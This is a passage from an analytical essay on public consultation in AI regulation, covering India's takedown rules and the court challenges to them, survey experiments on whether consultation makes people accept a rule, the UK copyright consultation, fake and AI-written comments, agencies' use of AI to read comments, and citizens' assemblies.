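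On the questions the draft had raised, the final rules look like the product of an ordinary consultation. The ministry dropped the fixed label size and narrowed the definition of synthetic content to exclude routine editing. ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026) also reports the narrower definition, but wrongly says the draft had proposed the 36-hour window. But nobody had been able to comment on the harshest changes.

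An American court would very probably have found the notice inadequate. The three-hour limit covers all unlawful content, not just synthetic content, so a discussion forum with no AI images had as little reason to comment on the draft as the chocolate makers did. The ministry could argue that the draft made the speed of removal an obvious next question by applying the removal duty to deepfakes, but that argument would not extend to such a forum. In California, the ministry would almost certainly have needed a new 45-day notice.

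Indian law offers much less protection. The Information Technology Act lets the government make these rules by publishing them in the official gazette, without requiring a draft. The 2014 consultation policy isn't a statute. In a 2016 case about dropped mobile phone calls, India's Supreme Court urged Parliament to pass a law like the American Administrative Procedure Act, but Parliament has not done so.

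The government has defended the time limit on its merits. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the ministry, told ThePrint that 36 hours is too long to leave a sexual deepfake online because "the damage is done" by then (*3 hrs to take down content*, 2026). He had in mind the sexualised images of women and children made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had led to a formal government notice in January. Singh also said platforms already remove copyrighted cricket clips within minutes, so they could act even faster than the rules require.

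This is a fair argument for speed in cases like those, but not for leaving the limit out of the draft. The Grok affair peaked after the comment period closed, which may explain why the ministry changed its mind. But the final rules came out about a month after the notice to X, so the affair doesn't explain why the ministry could not hold a short second round of comments.

A second round of consultation could have addressed disagreements over the removal deadline. The Broadband India Forum, whose patrons include Meta and Google, told ThePrint that two or three hours may not be enough for a company's internal checks. An industry expert called the limit "doable" because platforms already meet similar deadlines during elections. Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, a non-profit, warned that companies facing short deadlines and heavy liability will remove content in borderline cases. One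 proposal was to let platforms restrict a post temporarily while they reviewed the order. That might have given the government the speed it wanted without making the removal final, and comment periods are good at producing this kind of detail.

Industry associations asked for a consultation after the rules came out. At a closed meeting on 25 February, the ministry's top civil servant told companies there would be no extensions or exemptions, according to MediaNama (2026), an Indian news site on technology policy. In March, MediaNama filed a freedom of information request asking whether the ministry had consulted anyone, including other ministries, about the three-hour limit.

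The change to automated tools has caused more trouble so far. Large platforms must now find and block content that is "exactly identical" to something they have already removed under an order, so a single order sets off a search for copies (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *What is Modi’s automated takedown law*). Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months (Sinha, 2026, *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*). Meta attributes the rise to automatic detection of exact copies, not to more government orders.

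Two challenges to the automated tools rule have reached the Delhi High Court. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) brought the first after Instagram restricted two of its videos about Supreme Court hearings, and on 19 November 2026 the court issued notice, which calls on the other side to respond. Six days later Manu Jain, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing, filed a petition against the government and Meta. *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court* (Jha, 2026) lists some of the posts that Meta had blocked, including a wedding invitation and birthday wishes. Jain says all of them contained the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, and alleges that Meta used these as keywords. If that is right, the system is blocking much more than exact copies.

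In a consultation, platforms could have explained how matching software behaves at this scale and what happens when an innocent post reuses a photograph from a banned one. The government might have gone ahead anyway, but it would have known the risk.

On 3 December Meta argued that Jain should first have complained to its grievance officer, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027 (Hindustan Times, *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts*, 2026). The comedian Kunal Kamra is separately challenging the government's online portal for sending removal orders and an amendment on blocking content in the Bombay High Court. In July that court gave the government until 29 July to reply (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*, 2026).

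The Delhi petitions challenge the automated tools but not the three-hour limit, so companies still have to meet that limit. According to Sinha, government agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or roughly 1,900 a day.

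## Whether consultation makes people accept a rule

The people challenging India's rule on automated removal in the Delhi High Court had no chance to comment on it. They might have sued even with consultation, since they object to losing their posts as well as to how the ministry wrote the rule. Supporters of consultation tend to assume that people more readily accept a rule they dislike if officials first listened to them, or at least to someone like them. Political scientists have tested this assumption in experiments on food packaging, parks and schools rather than AI, and the results support only part of it.

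### One rule, five news stories

Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, showed 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 company leaders a newspaper article about an invented EU rule that would require organic packaging for all food. The companies worked in food, packaging, retail and hospitality, so the rule would have cost them money. The researchers randomly varied whom the article said the agency had consulted while preparing the rule.

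Respondents then rated the agency's decision-making procedure and, separately, its decision. The table gives the procedure ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone who wished to respond | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee with both kinds of group | 0.51 | 0.44 |

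Both audiences responded better to open consultation than to none, but citizens clearly preferred a committee with both sides on it. Citizens responded no better to a committee of business groups alone than to no consultation.

No form of consultation changed citizens' or company leaders' ratings of the rule itself by more than chance could explain. Citizens rated it about 0.7 and company leaders about 0.6. Politics mattered much more, with acceptance about 0.23 lower among the most right-wing citizens than among the most left-wing.

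Beyers and Arras also found that people who rated the procedure highly were more willing to accept the rule, especially if they were on the right and so inclined to dislike it. Among the most right-wing citizens, predicted acceptance was 0.36 for those who thought poorly of the procedure and 0.80 for those who thought well of it. Good procedure may win over opponents, but the cause could also run the other way, because people who like a rule seldom look for faults in how it was made.

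The experiment's results support the second reading. Across all citizens, rating the procedure at the top of the scale rather than the bottom was associated with about 0.51 more acceptance of the rule. If higher procedure ratings caused this acceptance, the balanced committee, which raised the ratings by about 0.17, should have raised acceptance by almost 0.09, but it had no measurable effect. Beyers and Arras advise caution about calling the link causal.

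The study may also overstate how much an ordinary consultation improves people's view of the procedure. In a trial run, one version of the article did not mention consultation, and many readers complained that they could not answer questions about it. The researchers therefore changed that version to say that neither business nor consumer organisations had taken part, so the 0.35 rating is for a process that readers knew was closed. Few people learn whether a rule on hiring software went through a comment period, and a consultation they haven't heard of cannot change their minds. Belgians are also used to committees of interest groups, and only 4.4% of the companies invited took part.

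### Being heard and getting one's way

*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) reports two other survey experiments, in which people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, while having had influence over it generally made little difference. The results in *Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2020) are more encouraging. In all twelve of the experiments it draws on, which had 5,352 participants in the Netherlands and Sweden, people thought a process with public participation was fairer than one that left the decision to elected representatives, even when the outcome went against them.

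These findings are compatible, because people can think a process was fair without accepting the decision. For example, someone may believe that a planning inquiry was fair and still oppose the proposed motorway.

The newest experiment, reported by Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, supports the same conclusion. They asked 2,083 South Korean adults about two invented local decisions, to spend more on a public park and to merge schools. Some read that the local government had consulted a forum of ordinary citizens, and others that the public had played no part. Both supporters and opponents of each policy rated the process as more legitimate when there had been a forum. The forum had a larger effect on people who distrusted politicians and other elites, and no detectable effect on the few who did not.

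Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether anyone accepted the decision. The decisions were also hypothetical and set in other people's towns. A forum may impress residents less when the decision is real and affects them, such as the closure of their local school.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who hear that others took part. Kim and colleagues cite a 2012 field experiment by Peter Esaiasson and others in which people found decision-making arrangements more legitimate when they could decide directly than when representatives or experts decided for them. But a comment period only lets people be heard, without giving them a share of the decision as a vote does. Comparing real commenters with everyone else would not show whether commenting makes people accept a rule, because people who write to an agency usually care more about the rule to begin with and may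 be angrier when they lose.

Rasmussen and Reher (*Inequality in interest group involvement*, 2022) found in British, American and German experiments that consultation adds less legitimacy in the public's eyes when some kinds of group take part much more than others. Giving the under-represented groups the policy they wanted did not make up for the loss, and the loss was greater when the decision favoured the over-represented groups.

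An agency that publishes a list of commenters on a rule for AI hiring software could lower its own standing if nearly all of them sell such software. It would do better to recruit job applicants to take part before it drafts the rule, as Goodwin proposes, than to hide the list.

### The British copyright consultation

British ministers wanted to settle when AI developers need copyright owners' permission to train models on books, songs and pictures. The government took comments on four options between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) shows how the roughly 10,100 people and organisations that used the online form were split on these options.

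| Option | Share of online respondents |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in every case | 88% |
| Leave the law alone | 7% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

The remaining 1.5% chose none of them. Another 1,400 or so responses came by email and generally took the same line.

About 300 online respondents supported the government's preferred plan. More than 3,000 responses followed templates from campaigners, but the templates do not explain the result. Even if 3,000 template responses had all come through the online form and backed licensing, removing them would leave support for licensing at about 83%.

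The figures don't measure British opinion, because writers, musicians and their organisations had the strongest reason to reply. The government acknowledged that their large response partly explains the result. Most responses from technology companies favoured one of the two exceptions.

Copyright then became a main point of dispute in Parliament over a data bill, and the resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on all four options before 18 March 2026. In the meantime, ministers held round tables and set up four working groups with more than fifty members.

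The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced that a copyright exception with an opt-out for rights holders was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Ministers cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and the speed of change in the AI industry. Some of the AI developers and researchers the plan was supposed to help had also objected, because other countries' laws are more permissive. The government promised to gather evidence and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that the reform would meet its objectives.

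The consultation almost certainly contributed to the retreat, though the parliamentary fight makes it impossible to say how much. The retreat was also partial, since some form of exemption remains possible, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*.

Little has happened since. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* calls for a legal duty on developers to disclose the works they train on. In its August 2026 reply, the government repeated that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review it had announced in March. In October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to complain that the government had not set out what regulatory action it intended to take (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked which minister was now responsible and when a separate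 consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, due that summer, would begin.

Nearly two years after the consultation opened, British law on AI training has not changed, which is the outcome 7% of online respondents asked for. The consultation could not make anyone accept a new rule, because the government has not passed one. But ministers did learn that most of the people who would have had to opt out rejected the plan, and they learned it before legislating instead of from lawsuits afterward.

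### Comments that cost nothing to write

Officials could recognise the British templates by their repeated wording, which the chatbot campaign that Rosenblum-Sellers imagines would not have. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tried something similar in 2019 by having a model write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and submitting them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments the government received on the plan. People who later tried to tell them from human comments did no better than guessing. Weiss withdrew the comments, but today's models are far more capable than the one used.

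Fake comments predate this technology. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the comments on the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 internet proposal were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced millions of them, and a college student used software to submit 7.7 million more under invented names.

Large numbers of such comments mainly give officials more to read. About 80 British officials read the responses to the copyright consultation, roughly 144 each.

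Comments that take little effort to produce may also do more harm to public acceptance than to the rules. A large campaign used to show at least that many people cared enough to sign. If officials can no longer tell whether 50,000 letters came from 50,000 people, they have a reason to ignore all of them, including the real ones. Identity checks would help against invented names but would also deter anonymous commenters, such as an engineer who knows about a fault in an employer's model.

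### Software that reads the comments

Agencies already use software to read public comments when there are too many. Cary Coglianese, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel in July 2026 that federal agencies have used AI for years to analyse comments. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports that contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. The British government has built a tool called Consult for the same job. It first used Consult in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and said the results nearly matched what officials had found by reading them.

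Agencies could use AI to answer comments as well as sort them. In the summer of 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office, announced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that would automate the most laborious parts of rulemaking and help remove half of all federal regulations. The office has since disbanded, but Aida takes the idea seriously in *Ticking the Boxes*, imagining a housing department that uses AI to draft a repeal, analyse the comments and write the replies, with one person checking the drafts. The replies might be more detailed than usual, but possibly no one at the department would have read even the best comment in full or discussed it with a colleague.

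Aida worries that the law treats written replies as evidence that somebody thought about the objections, though they are now weak evidence. An agency could tell a model to rebut every critical comment. An employee given the same order might come to doubt the rule while writing its defence, but a model might not. Aida admits that officials sometimes ignore comments without any software, but software would make it easier to ignore them thoroughly.

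In 1936, in a case about fees at a stockyard, the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it also said that subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence. In 1941 it discouraged judges from questioning officials about how they had reached their decisions. Both rulings concerned a proceeding closer to a trial than to notice and comment. An agency could still use them to argue that sorting comments with a program is like having subordinates sift evidence, and a challenger who suspects that nobody read the comments would struggle to prove it.

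Missing a point in the comments is a greater risk for agencies than being found to use software, because a judge can send a rule back over one overlooked objection. A program that groups comments by theme is most likely to miss a comment that fits no theme, such as a single radiologist's remark about older scanners. Officials could reduce the risk by reading every comment the program could not place, along with a random sample of the rest.

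A biased comment filter would be worse than a careless one. At the July panel, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell a program to discard any comment that mentions race or gender. Nobody has shown that an agency has done this. But in 2025, Department of Government Efficiency staff had ChatGPT judge, in fewer than 120 characters each, whether humanities grants counted as diversity programmes that officials wanted to cut. This became public only because of a lawsuit over the grants.

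In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher argues that the public may already have a right to know when agencies use AI in rulemaking. Courts require agencies to reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule and to explain the assumptions of any computer model they rely on. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, filed a comment asking the federal personnel office whether it had used AI on a proposed rule about civil servants, what instructions it had given the software and how staff had checked the output. Ascher concedes that the duty to disclose might not cover every use of AI, and a program that only sorts comments seems the hardest use to bring under it. The agency would probably at least have to give a reasoned reply to the request.

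The British government took the opposite course on copyright and promised that a person would read every response without using AI. It made this promise after the consultation closed, during a dispute with people who feared that AI would replace them. None of the experiments on consultation and acceptance tested whether consultation still increases acceptance when people learn that software read their answers, and the promise suggests that ministers did not want to test this themselves.

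### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems because nobody can flood it. Organisers send invitations to random addresses or telephone numbers, then draw members from those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the subject in small groups and vote on recommendations. Organisers of a deliberative poll choose people in a similar way but ask them the same questions before and after the discussion to see how their opinions change.

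Taiwan has the best example of a public consultation that preceded a law on AI. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers to discuss online scams, many of which used faked videos of celebrities. They met online for a day in groups of about ten. The proposals that won strong support included making large platforms verify who pays for advertisements and holding platforms liable for losses when they fail to act. In July Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that does both and requires advertisements to disclose faked images of people. The law closely matched the proposals and soon followed them, but the scams were already a public scandal, so legislators had other reasons to act.

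Belgium's assembly on AI met too late to change the EU's AI Act. In early 2024, while Belgium chaired the meetings of EU ministers, its government brought 60 randomly chosen residents together over three weekends to write a vision for AI in Europe. EU negotiators had already agreed the content of the Act in December 2023, and no later EU rule can be clearly traced to the assembly.

Kim and colleagues tested this kind of assembly, and their results suggest that it improves how people see a decision, even people who were not invited. Assemblies also reach people who would never read a draft rule, including job applicants rejected by software. However, the organisers choose the question and the experts, and most people who are invited decline. Sixty people drawn by lot also cannot be expected to know, for example, that a required test fails on older scanners.

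Citizens' assemblies suit the value judgements in a rule better than its technical parts. An agency could ask an assembly how many honest claimants a fraud-detection program may wrongly accuse for each cheat it catches, then put the draft rule out for ordinary comment. But no American statute gives the assembly's answer special weight. An agency that ignored it would risk only embarrassment, unless someone also filed the recommendations as a comment.

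### Consultation that changes nothing

In Beyers and Arras's study, an article reporting consultations that had never happened was enough to raise respondents' ratings of the procedure. The researchers call it a possibly disturbing implication that official and media accounts of how a rule was made could be used to manipulate people. Critics of consultation go further and suspect that its purpose is to manufacture consent.

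The experiments suggest that a sham consultation would do little to make people accept a rule. The invented consultations improved opinions of the procedure but did not change opinions of the rule. Citizens also gave no credit for consulting a committee of business groups, a common form of sham. Rasmussen and Reher's finding on unequal participation suggests the same. A government that asks for approval may also not get it, as British ministers found when only 3% of online respondents backed their plan.

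The people who lose most from a rule are harder to deceive about whether consultation influenced it than the general public, because they read the final text while the public mostly sees headlines. The unions in California and the civil society groups that helped draft the EU's code of practice quickly noticed that their requests had not been adopted, and publicised it.

A consultation that changes nothing can still be genuine if the draft was good or the objections were weak. A useful test is whether officials gave reasons that an informed opponent would have to take seriously. US law at least tries to enforce this by requiring agencies to respond to comments, while EU law mostly does not. AI makes the test less reliable, because a model can write thousands of individual replies to comments that no official has read. A dated record of which officials read the main objections, and what they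 changed or refused to change as a result, would be harder to fake.
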